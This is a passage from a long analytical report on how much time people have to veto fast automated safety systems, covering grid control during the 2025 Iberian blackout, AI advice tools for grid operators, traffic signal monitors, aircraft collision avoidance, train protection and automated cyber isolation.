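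Manual switching, in which operators connect and disconnect lines, transformers and other equipment, is the slowest layer. Nothing happens until the operators act, so they have all the authority that a human-in-the-loop arrangement can give, but they may lack time or knowledge. On 10 August 1996, oscillations in the power flowing between Oregon and California grew from about 25 to 1,600 megawatts in some 70 seconds and blacked out much of western North America. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues used a model of that day's grid to remove each of three parallel lines in turn. Damping, which measures how quickly an oscillation dies away, fell from 4.8% to about 2% when either of the first two lines was removed. It fell to −4.1% when the third was removed, which means the oscillation would have grown. An operator deciding whether to disconnect one of these lines would have needed to know how their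 effects differed.

With more time, or a more obvious cause, manual switching can work well. On 6 April 2026, a crew's work on a switch in the eastern United States required a 500-kilovolt line to be out of service, and voltage oscillations appeared over a wide area. They died away when the line went back into service. The Czech grid also gave people some warning on 4 July 2025. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), overloads began to grow a couple of minutes after a broken wire had tripped a line. (ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission grid operators.)

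| Layer | Typical time | Vetoes left to the control room | Vetoes left to engineers, owners and regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault clearing | Under 0.1 s | How long the line stays out; arming of reclosing | Relay settings; choice of equipment |
| Automatic load shedding | Fractions of a second per stage | When customers return | Thresholds and choice of customers; legal duty to have the scheme |
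| Automatic generation control | Seconds to minutes | Continuation; arming, for one plant or all | Targets, limits and choice of program |
| Manual switching | Minutes | Every action, including the first | Procedures and operators' authority |

### Iberia: a morning of oscillations

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within a minute and a half. ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. More than 50 million people lost power, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, and some parts of Spain were without it for 16 hours.

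The cause lay in reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work but strongly affects voltage. Equipment that supplies reactive power, such as a lightly loaded line, raises the voltage. Equipment that absorbs it, such as a shunt reactor (a large coil connected to the grid), lowers the voltage.

Voltages in Spain began to vary noticeably at about 10:30. Two oscillations in power and frequency followed. The first, at 0.63 hertz, lasted from 12:03 to about 12:08, and the panel traced it to power-electronic converters in southern Spain. The second, at 0.2 hertz, lasted from 12:19 to about 12:22 and was a familiar pattern in which distant parts of the European grid swing against each other.

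Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed protocol, reducing Spain's exports to France and switching in lines to tie the grid together more firmly. They also set the high-voltage direct-current link between the two countries to carry constant power, which Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, describes as highly effective against oscillations. The voltage dipped during the oscillations, so Spanish operators disconnected shunt reactors to support it.

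The oscillations stopped. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues cite estimates that damping of the first rose from near zero to about 6%, and damping of the second rose to about 4%. But the 11 lines that operators had switched in supplied reactive power, and lower exports reduced the load on other lines. Both raised the voltage, though ENTSO-E says it was still within its operating range.

EPRI judges the operators' measures less favorably. It estimated damping at or below 1% during the oscillations and concluded that the measures treated symptoms without removing the cause. The low figures are weak evidence of whether the measures worked, because they describe the periods when the grid was oscillating, and later estimates show an improvement. EPRI's other observation, that oscillations kept returning that morning, is harder to rebut.

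### The last 90 seconds

By 12:32 the grid looked calm again, with voltages below 420 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt network. Then they began to rise.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Voltage rises as large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
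| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces start to disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding operates |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops exporting |

Spanish rules required the renewable plants to run at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output and did not respond to voltage. When the plants produced less, they also absorbed less reactive power. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that the 500-megawatt reduction could have removed about 100 megavolt-amperes (the reactive counterpart of megawatts) of reactive absorption. The Granada plants had been absorbing another 165 megavolt-amperes when their transformer tripped. Each disconnection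 pushed the voltage higher and brought other plants closer to their limits.

The Granada trip would have been very hard to foresee from a control room. The transmission side of the transformer was at 417.9 kilovolts, within even the stricter European limit of 420. An overvoltage relay caused the trip, and such relays often measure voltage on the plant's side of the transformer. Albustami and Taha explain that a transformer set for an earlier, lower grid voltage can pass on too high a voltage when the grid voltage rises. Control rooms often have no measurement from the plant's side, so the operators may have had no usable warning of the first trip.

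The second trip followed 19 seconds later and the third about one second after that. The supervisor in the earlier worked example, with a median response time of 30 seconds, would respond within 19 seconds only about 18% of the time. That estimate is generous, because the example involves pressing only one button, whereas these operators would have had to recognize that a cascade had started and choose several pieces of equipment to switch.

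The final voltage peak was also brief on a human timescale. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). This overvoltage helped to black out Spain and Portugal, but it did not qualify as a voltage violation on the European scale for classifying grid incidents, which counts one only after 30 seconds.

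### Reactors that nobody could connect in time

Spain had equipment that could have absorbed much more reactive power. ENTSO-E found that about 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators could not connect the rest in time because they switched reactors by hand and each decision took time. They had disconnected some of the idle reactors a few minutes earlier, during the oscillations.

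Albustami and Taha cite the final report's conclusion that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts itself could have limited the voltage in that time, such as generators with automatic voltage control or a STATCOM, an electronic device that typically responds within 100 milliseconds. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), slides the panel presented to an American grid-engineering group, also lists reactors, lines and transformer settings as manual controls, and generators, STATCOMs and direct-current converter stations as automatic ones.

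The operators had been busy all morning. EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage target of a direct-current link. Control rooms usually have software that simulates what could go wrong next, but it tends to run every five to fifteen minutes. Operators who switch faster than that are working on a grid the software has not yet analysed. (EPRI could not establish which such tools the Spanish control room had.)

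People had much longer to act earlier in the day. EPRI notes that after the overvoltage at about 10:30, operators did not begin running the grid more cautiously, for example by starting hydroelectric plants that could control voltage. In recorded calls, they said the south was short of such plants and mentioned the market's merit order, the ranking of plants by price, as an obstacle to adding more. The recordings do not show whether they thought they had the authority to depart from it. Power companies with a stake in the dispute paid for EPRI's study, so its emphasis on the control room warrants some caution. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports Red Eléctrica's reply that it "did not fail" and that the panel had found no breach on its part that could have caused the blackout.

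Plant owners also had a veto over the settings of the relays that disconnected their plants. The panel found that many of these settings departed from the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Some relays tripped below the required voltage, and others tripped without the short delay that would have let a brief peak pass. The rules also left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Engineers and regulators could have changed any of these settings and rules in the preceding years.

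### Load shedding built for another failure

The automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal worked as designed, but it could not stop the collapse because it is meant to correct a shortage of generation that lowers the frequency. By the time the frequency fell, high voltage had already disconnected generators and was still disconnecting more.

Shedding load may have made matters worse. Disconnecting customers removes equipment that absorbs reactive power and reduces the current in the lines, so the voltage tends to rise. EPRI warns that load shedding can speed up a collapse on a grid that already struggles with high voltage. A person with a perfect veto over the scheme would still have faced a bad choice, because leaving customers connected would not have replaced the missing generation.

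In the panel's simulations, more inertia would not have prevented the loss of step either. The panel found that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. It recommends that generators actively control voltage wherever possible, that grid companies check plants' protection settings, and that new defence plans respond to fast voltage changes. POWER Magazine's summary says that grid companies should also switch shunt reactors automatically. Enlit reports a more cautious recommendation, that companies analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the recommended solutions as deployable with existing technology, but the panel cannot compel anyone to adopt them.

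Other countries already use automatic switching. France uses it for about half of its reactors and capacitors (capacitors supply reactive power), according to EPRI. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault caused 35 such devices to switch in quick succession. Voltages briefly went too high and too low, but the grid kept operating and no customers lost power.

Automatic devices can also switch too often, and EPRI notes that designers have to size and place them carefully to avoid this. An oscillation makes this harder, because a controller that reacted to every dip and peak would connect and disconnect reactors repeatedly. At 0.2 hertz, each swing lasts five seconds. The controller would have to wait through several swings and still finish switching within the 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the Granada trip. That looks feasible, but engineers would need to test it on the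 grid in question.

Operators would lose the veto over the first switching of each reactor. They could still reverse it, disarm the controller during maintenance and ask for different settings. A mistaken connection lowers the local voltage until someone undoes it, which is usually less harmful than disconnecting customers. The case for giving up this veto is therefore stronger for reactors than for most emergency equipment.

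North Macedonia had a similar blackout three weeks after the Iberian collapse. ENTSO-E (2026) found that the country's grid had been running above 420 kilovolts, which tripped every transformer between the 400- and 110-kilovolt networks.

### AI in the control room

The automatic equipment that acted in Iberia followed fixed rules and thresholds. AI has entered grid operation mainly as a source of advice for people who have minutes or longer to decide. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) identifies GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It searches for several good but different ways to solve a problem and presents evidence for and against each one. Its designers hope this will prevent operators from accepting a single recommendation unchecked or dismissing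 it without considering it. The operator makes the decision, but the intervals between the Iberian trips would all have been too short to weigh several options.

Newer projects mostly follow the same pattern. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support operators in real time and to speed up studies of new grid connections. American utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) describes PJM's first summit on applying AI to its work, held in October 2026, where a board member called for "responsible optimism". *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) describes a machine-learning project by the Texas grid operator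 and MIT for planning new connections, not for live control.

Learned emergency controllers are still mostly a research subject. Researchers typically train a neural network on a simulated grid, scoring the results of actions such as shedding load. Such a controller might handle a failure that nobody had written a rule for, which the Iberian load-shedding scheme could not do. But its training depends on how accurate the simulation is. A simulation of Spain's grid on the morning of the blackout would have needed the true settings of the plants' relays and the behaviour of rooftop solar panels, and investigators had trouble getting such data even afterwards.

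Albustami and Taha use equations instead of a trained network to predict in advance whether an event, such as a plant tripping or an operator switching in a line, would push the voltage at any plant's relay above its setting before other equipment could respond. In simulations that included a 2,000-node grid, their method caught every event that led to a second trip within the relays' time window. Where the data on a plant are too poor, it reports that the plant cannot be certified as safe. Such a warning before 12:32 could have given operators a reason to reconnect reactors while they still had time, but no one has yet shown that the method works in a live control room.

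If a grid company installed a learned emergency controller, its staff would have the same vetoes as for a conventional one, but the veto over settings would be harder to use. An engineer can read a threshold of 49 hertz, work out when it will apply and change it to 48.8. A neural network has no comparable number for a particular decision, so the engineer would have to retrain it or place fixed limits around it, then test the result. Poor records would add to the difficulty. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Wilden also lists outputs that people cannot audit among the obstacles to wider use.

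## Traffic control: road signals, aircraft and trains

Traffic control also combines a slow loop, in which people plan and adjust the flow of vehicles over minutes or hours, with a fast one, in which separate equipment reacts within seconds or less when a collision is possible. On roads and railways, this equipment acts by itself to put traffic into a safe state, for example by stopping a train. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and on most aircraft a pilot has to carry out the equipment's last-minute instruction.

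| | Slow loop | Fast loop | What people can do once the fast loop has acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Signal timing, over seconds to minutes | Conflict monitor, in about 0.3 s | Reset it after removing the fault |
| Air | Air traffic control, minutes ahead | Collision avoidance system, 15 to 35 s ahead | Follow its instruction or not |
| Rail | Signalling and driving, over minutes | Automatic train protection, which orders braking in about a second | Release the brakes, but only when the system permits |

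### Signal timing

A signal controller, a small computer in a roadside cabinet, sets when each stream of traffic gets a green light. Many controllers repeat a plan that an engineer drew up from past traffic counts. Adaptive ones run a control loop in which detectors count approaching vehicles, software estimates the queues, and the controller lengthens or shortens the greens. SCOOT, a British system from around 1980, can move the end of a green by a few seconds just before it is due, and can change the length of the signal cycle every few minutes. Newer systems use AI, such as a neural network that engineers train on simulated traffic to reduce waiting times.

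At a single junction, an operator has time to veto many of these changes. The operator can hold a green for a fire engine, reject a new plan or return the junction to a fixed one. But if 300 junctions across a city each run a 90-second cycle, more than three cycles begin every second, and no operator can judge each one. Operators can still switch off the adaptive program for a junction or a district, and engineers can set its limits, such as the shortest green and the longest wait. Google's Green Light works more slowly, recommending changes to a city's signal plans that the city's engineers then accept or reject.

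Most mistakes in signal timing delay road users rather than endanger them. But conflicting green signals can cause fatal crashes, so engineers use a separate device to guard against them.

### The conflict monitor

A conflict monitor in the same cabinet measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps, so it can detect conflicting greens whether the cause is a software error, a failed switch or a wiring fault. American monitors follow TS 2, a standard from the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA). The current edition of TS 2 is *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements Version 03 07* (2021).

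The 450 milliseconds that engineers commonly give as the trigger time is an upper limit. Eberle Design's *NSM-3E Signal Monitor Unit Operations Manual* describes a monitor, built to the older TS 1 standard, that never reacts to a conflict shorter than 200 milliseconds, always reacts to one longer than 450, and typically reacts at 350. The company's *MMU2-1600G series Malfunction Management Unit Operations Manual* (2020) gives a figure of 300 milliseconds for a TS 2 model. A car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in 300 milliseconds.

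The short wait prevents brief electrical disturbances from shutting down the junction. The TS 2 model can also detect an intermittent conflict. Its timer pauses when the conflict disappears and returns to zero only after 666 milliseconds without one, so three 100-millisecond conflicts half a second apart are enough to trigger it.

A relay then switches the lamps from the controller to a flashing circuit. The relay needs power to maintain normal operation, so the junction also starts flashing if the monitor loses power. After a malfunction, TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, guidance from the Texas transport department, calls for flashing red in every direction, so all drivers must stop and take turns. The guidance also allows flashing for maintenance, for passing trains and on a night-time schedule. In these cases, engineers may give the main road flashing yellow.

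Engineers decide beforehand what counts as a conflict. The TS 2 model has 16 channels, one for each group of lamps, so there are 120 possible pairs. The monitor treats every pair as conflicting unless a technician has soldered a wire onto a plug-in card to permit it. If someone changes the card or another monitored setting, the unit beeps and keeps using the old settings until a person confirms the change.

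A police officer or technician can put the junction into its safe state, flashing signals, at any time with a switch in the cabinet. To end the flashing after a conflict, someone has to reset the monitor, but it will start the flashing again if the fault is still there. Neither cutting the power nor holding down the reset button prevents this. Staff at a control centre can read the monitor's data over a network, but they can change its settings only for 15 minutes after someone presses a button on the unit itself.

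The monitor also limits what an AI timing program can do. For example, it checks that each yellow lasts at least 2.7 seconds, so a program that cut a yellow to two seconds would put the junction into flashing mode. In 2014, University of Michigan researchers took control of real traffic signals over a wireless network, with the road agency's permission. They could change the lights, but the monitor prevented conflicting greens. They noted that an attacker could deliberately trigger the monitor, and a technician would then have to reset each junction in person.

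The monitor has no information about the traffic. It would not detect that a pedestrian needed longer to cross, or that a technician had soldered the wrong wire and permitted a dangerous pair of signals. The people who set the limits remain responsible for those mistakes.

### How TCAS warns pilots

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by changing their routes and altitudes, usually minutes ahead. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard backup in case this fails. It is compulsory worldwide on large passenger and cargo aircraft, as Londner and Moss (2017) note in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*.

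TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. It divides the distance to each aircraft by the closing speed to estimate the time until closest approach. Two airliners flying head-on, each at 450 knots, close at a quarter of a nautical mile per second, so they have 40 seconds left when they are 10 nautical miles apart.

TCAS usually issues a traffic advisory first, 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude. This prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare. If the danger continues, TCAS issues a resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. This calls for or forbids a change in vertical speed, such as a climb, a descent or levelling off. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that they do not send both aircraft the same way. TCAS then reassesses every second and can strengthen, weaken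 or reverse the advisory.

The system's timing assumes that the pilot begins to respond within five seconds and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of the force of gravity. If *v* is the required vertical speed, *a* the acceleration and *d* the pilot's delay, an aircraft that was flying level has moved this far by time *t*, once it has reached the required speed:

height change = *v* × (*t* − *d* − *v* / 2*a*)

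A standard climb of 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second, and the aircraft accelerates into it at about 8 feet per second squared. If the pilot responds after the assumed five-second delay, the aircraft gains 25 × (25 − 5 − 1.6) = 460 feet in the 25 seconds after the advisory, where the 1.6 seconds accounts for the time spent accelerating. Each further second of delay reduces the height gained by 25 feet. If the advisory later strengthens or reverses, TCAS allows only 2.5 seconds for the new response.

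In its standard form TCAS keeps the pilot in the loop, so a pilot can veto an advisory simply by doing nothing.

### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's accident investigators published this sequence in 2004:

| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 s | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
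| 43 s | The controller in Zurich instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 s | TCAS directs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 s | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 s | TCAS directs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 s | TCAS directs the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew were starting to descend when TCAS directed them to climb, and they continued down after the controller's second instruction. The aircraft collided because the crews followed different plans. Either the controller's plan or the TCAS plan would probably have kept them apart if both crews had followed it.

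The controller was working alone at two workstations, and his equipment did not show him what TCAS had advised. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but he did not take in the message. His instruction reached the cockpit in time and changed what the aircraft did, so it met the usual tests of effective human intervention, but it was dangerous because he did not know that it contradicted the TCAS advice.

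International rules now clearly require pilots to follow the advisory even when it contradicts a controller's instruction, according to guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association. A controller who learns of an advisory must stop giving that aircraft instructions until the crew report that the conflict is over. The pilot can therefore still veto the manoeuvre, but the controller no longer can.

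### How often pilots follow the advisories

Aircraft can now transmit their advisories to radar stations on the ground. For *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, a study for Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) collected a year of these messages from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. For 144 of them, the messages lacked the vertical speed limit needed to judge the pilot's response.

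They assessed the others in two ways. Method A checks whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. Method B allows for the pilot's five-second delay and the time an aircraft needs to accelerate.

| Response after 8 seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% (including no response) | 31% |
| No response | | 9% |
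| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The difference comes mainly from advisories to level off, which made up 65% of the total and began at an average vertical speed above 2,100 feet per minute. A pilot who waits the permitted five seconds and then responds exactly as TCAS assumes can reduce that speed by about 1,450 feet per minute in the remaining three seconds. The aircraft is then still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, and Method A may classify the response as opposite. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A overcounts opposite responses for this reason. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of controllers and pilots, nevertheless repeats the figures of 38% correct and 34% opposite.

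Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites the same study as finding that 58.7% of responses were correct. Airbus does not specify which flights this figure covers, but it almost certainly comes from Method B and includes only airlines and cargo operators. Together they responded correctly 468 times out of 798, or 58.6%, and the other percentages Airbus gives also match. Business jets, at 40%, and military and other flights, at 41%, lower the average for all aircraft to 55%.

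Even by Method B, the fairer measure of pilots' behaviour, pilots correctly followed only about 31% of advisories to climb or descend, compared with about 24% by Method A. The share stayed below a third when the researchers checked again after 12 or 16 seconds. Among 38 aircraft that were flying level when they received such an advisory, by Method B, pilots responded correctly in two cases and didn't respond in 24. Pilots also responded incorrectly to more than half of the advisories that TCAS had strengthened or reversed, which are the most urgent, although there were few of these.

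The consequences of not responding are harder to measure. In close encounters where pilots did not respond to a climb advisory, the aircraft passed an average of 297 feet apart vertically, and in one case 24 feet apart. The average was 625 feet when pilots responded correctly, but there were only two such cases. The radar updated only every four seconds, so the timing of each response is uncertain.

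Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots failed to respond, but gaps in training may be part of the reason. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of an earlier survey of pilots, reports that training covered advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude only about 30% of the time. Among pilots who had been involved in an event where a crew did not follow an advisory, about 5% had received no TCAS training in the previous five years.

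### Letting the autopilot respond

An autopilot can carry out the advisory instead. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, published in 2011 under the European programme to modernise air traffic management, tested this in simulations. Its main measure was the risk ratio, the risk of a near collision with TCAS as a percentage of the risk without it. With pilots responding by hand, and 20% of them ignoring advisories, the ratio was 32.3%.

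The next simulation gave every aircraft an autopilot that began to respond after four seconds. If the autopilot responded to every advisory, the risk ratio fell to 12.5%. If the pilots who had ignored advisories before continued to do so, the ratio fell only to 30.9%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from making sure that the aircraft responded, rather than from a faster or more precise manoeuvre. A slow autopilot could even do harm, as the ratio rose to 38.6% with a seven-second delay and the same share of ignored advisories.

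A faster response could also allow TCAS to wait longer before issuing an advisory. In another simulation, the advisories came three seconds later and the autopilot responded in two seconds. The risk was still about 60% lower than with manual responses, and TCAS issued fewer needless advisories to aircraft about to level off 1,000 feet apart. However, the later timing made one rare type of encounter worse. In one example, the vertical distance between the aircraft fell from 1,200 feet to 50.

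Airbus sells an autopilot that can fly collision-avoidance manoeuvres automatically. A traffic advisory arms this function, and a resolution advisory starts the manoeuvre. When the conflict is over, the aircraft returns towards its earlier altitude. The crew supervise the manoeuvre (on the loop) instead of flying it (in the loop), but they can disconnect the autopilot at any time and take over.

In an analysis of more than 130,000 flights by A350 and A380 aircraft, Airbus found that crews left the autopilot on during 91% of resolution advisories. This is strong evidence that pilots accept the system, but it doesn't establish that crews had good reasons to disconnect the autopilot in the other 9% of cases. When Airbus published the figures, airlines had activated this autopilot function on only slightly more than 30% of A320-family and A330 aircraft. Airbus now activates it on all new aircraft.

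### Automatic train protection

Automatic train protection compares a train's speed with the highest speed from which it can still stop in time. If the train is a distance *x* from the point where it must stop and can brake at a rate *a*, that speed is

*v* = √(2*ax*)

A train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared must be travelling at no more than about 95 km/h when it is 500 metres from its stopping point. Real systems set a lower limit to allow for slippery rails and the time the brakes take to respond. The European Train Control System (ETCS) first warns the driver, then usually applies the ordinary brakes, and finally applies the emergency brakes.

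The driver can always brake earlier or harder than the system requires. If the system brakes because the train is too fast, the driver can regain control once the train has slowed enough, or in some countries only after it has stopped. If the train passes the point where its permission to travel ends, the driver cannot cancel the emergency braking until the train has stopped. To pass a stop signal deliberately, for example because it is broken, the driver needs the signaller's permission and must select an override beforehand.

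Britain's older Automatic Warning System sounds a horn as the train approaches a signal that is not green, and applies the brakes unless the driver presses a button within about two seconds. On busy lines, drivers press the button so often that pressing it can become a habit. In October 1999, a driver near Paddington station in London cancelled the warning for a red signal and continued past it. The resulting collision at Ladbroke Grove killed 31 people. Under the newer British system, a driver who passes a protected red signal cannot release the brakes until the train has had time to stop.

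Drivers or engineers can still switch off these systems when they are faulty. In 1997, an express train travelled towards London with its warning system switched off because of a fault and its automatic train protection not in use. It passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train, killing seven people.

### Should a person take the last action?

The best argument for leaving the last action to a pilot is that the pilot may have information that TCAS lacks. American crews may decline an advisory if they believe following it would be unsafe, or if they can see the other aircraft and are certain of staying clear. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of American radar data in which 51% of advisories concerned aircraft safely separated by 500 feet in altitude and 12% came during approaches to parallel runways, cases in which a pilot may be right to ignore the advisory.

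This matters for the European simulations, in which the share of pilots who ignore advisories depends only on altitude. If real pilots ignore mainly the harmless ones, an automatic response would prevent fewer collisions than the simulations suggest. Londner and Moss tested a related question with data from 80,955 American encounters and found that a pilot's response depended most directly on five things, including whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's vertical direction and how far away the other aircraft was. Their simulations of dangerous encounters using this pattern suggested that standard models may underestimate the risk of collision. Pilots therefore do not seem to ignore only the harmless advisories.

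TCAS also has limits that its designers chose in advance. It issues no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground, where a descent could be fatal and nearby traffic is often normal. On 29 January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington, killing 67 people. American investigators reported that the jet's crew had received a traffic advisory 19 seconds earlier. At that height the pilots had to find and avoid the helicopter without further help from TCAS, so designers should not assume that people will cope where the automation stops.

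On balance, the evidence favours an automatic response that the pilot can disconnect. It protects against pilots who freeze, hesitate or follow a conflicting instruction, and still lets a crew refuse an advisory that would send them towards a mountain. Using this veto is demanding, because a pilot who disconnects the autopilot has to fly the aircraft within the same few seconds. The British warning button suggests that people may also cancel by habit if cancelling is easy and most warnings are harmless. Railways and road junctions have much less reason to let anyone cancel the automatic response, since a stopped train or a flashing signal is usually safe.

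Flight recorders could provide better evidence than radar on when pilots should disconnect the autopilot. IATA recommends that airlines check their own recordings with Method B, and planned to add its measures to a shared airline data service in 2025. Airlines would also need to examine the cases where crews did disconnect, and calculate how close the aircraft would have come if the autopilot had stayed on.

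## Automated cyber response: blocking, isolation and account lockout

Automatic cyber defences are meant to stop intruders before they can steal data, encrypt it or take over equipment. They can block network traffic, kill a running program, isolate a computer from the network or disable a user's account. Some of these actions take milliseconds and others take minutes. Unlike a short circuit or a speeding train, which follows physical laws, an intruder can choose when and how fast to act, and can study the defence first.

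### From first alert to isolation

An automatic response usually has four stages: detection, scoring, choosing an action and executing it. In detection, software on the computers and in the network flags suspicious events, such as an unusual login. In scoring, the software combines related events and estimates how likely they are to be an attack.

Microsoft has published the timing of one response by its Defender security software at QNET, a direct-selling company. Some time after 08:30, an employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more malicious code.

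| Time | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Detection | Two detection engines raise alerts within the same second |
| 09:25:02 | Scoring and choice | Defender classifies the activity as a real attack and selects isolation |
| 09:25:16 | Execution | The isolation procedure starts |
| 09:25:28 | Execution | The computer can communicate only with Defender |

The response took 128 seconds, including 102 seconds for scoring and selection. Microsoft reports that the attack did not spread and that no further malicious activity followed. It published the case to promote a new feature, so the timing may not be typical.

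Defender selected isolation only 26 seconds before completing it. The first alerts came about two minutes before completion, but they concerned the attack, not the isolation. If notified as soon as Defender made the choice, the supervisor in the earlier worked example with a median response time of 30 seconds would have had about a 39% chance of cancelling in time. If notified when execution began, 12 seconds before completion, that supervisor would have had about a 3% chance.

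Microsoft's documentation of the function, called automatic attack disruption, describes how staff can exclude computers beforehand and release them afterwards, but it describes no pause in which they can cancel a pending isolation. Defender does label the titles of incidents it is likely to disrupt, which could give an attentive analyst some warning. In practice, though, the analyst's veto only limits how long the isolation lasts.

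### Which actions take less than a second

The 12 seconds for isolation in this table come from QNET. The other times are typical orders of magnitude, and products vary.

| Action | Time once the software has decided | Under a second? | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a packet | Microseconds to milliseconds | Yes | Change the rule or end the block |
| Kill a process | Milliseconds to about a second | Usually | Restart the program, but not recover unsaved work |
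| Isolate a computer | Seconds to minutes (12 s at QNET) | Rarely | Reconnect it |
| Disable an account | Under a second on one server, longer across a network | Only in part | Re-enable it |

A firewall compares each packet, a small unit of network traffic, with rules that someone wrote earlier. A busy connection can carry hundreds of thousands of packets a second, so nobody can review them individually. Security software on a computer can stop a running program without contacting a central server.

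Isolation usually takes longer because a central service has to send the computer a command and wait for it to take effect. Disabling an account requires only a quick change to the company's directory, its central list of users, but the change may take time to reach other servers. An intruder who has already logged in may also keep some access until the session expires, which can take an hour or more.

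The fastest actions depend on a simple test, such as whether a file matches one the supplier knows is malicious. When the software must combine several pieces of evidence, as at QNET, scoring can take far longer than the action.

### The attacker sets the time budget

Engineers can calculate how long a generator will tolerate a short circuit, which was between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds in the earlier example. A cyber defence must act before the intruder's next harmful step, which may be seconds or months away. Security companies often measure the time available by breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access to a network and their first move to another system in it.

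CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that the average breakout time for criminal intruders fell to 29 minutes in 2025. It calls this a 65% increase in speed since 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes of first access. CrowdStrike sells automated response, so it has a commercial interest in showing that people are too slow.

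Defender's 128-second response would have been too slow in the 27-second case, as would a human one. But the average leaves about 27 minutes for a person to approve an isolation that otherwise takes as long as QNET's, and even the four-minute theft leaves 112 seconds. These calculations assume that the first alert comes as soon as the intruder gets in. At QNET it may have come up to 53 minutes after the employee opened the file, so faster detection could matter more than removing the approval step.

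An average also does not show how many attacks are fast. If nine intruders each break out in three minutes and the tenth takes 263, the average is 29 minutes, but a company that needs ten minutes to approve isolation would contain only the tenth in time. To choose an approval time, a company would need the whole distribution of breakout times, which CrowdStrike's headline figures do not provide.

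Independent measurements of breakout time are hard to find. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives figures from investigations by Mandiant, a Google business that also sells security services. Some criminals specialise in gaining access, then hand it to another group. The median time to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the initial break-in. The figure therefore measures how well criminals prepare, and the second group may do nothing harmful for some time. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that only 9% of the investigations in 2025 involved such a hand-off.

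Kutscher also reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days (the dwell time), and 122 days in espionage cases. Waiting a few minutes for approval would matter very little against intruders who had already gone unnoticed for weeks.

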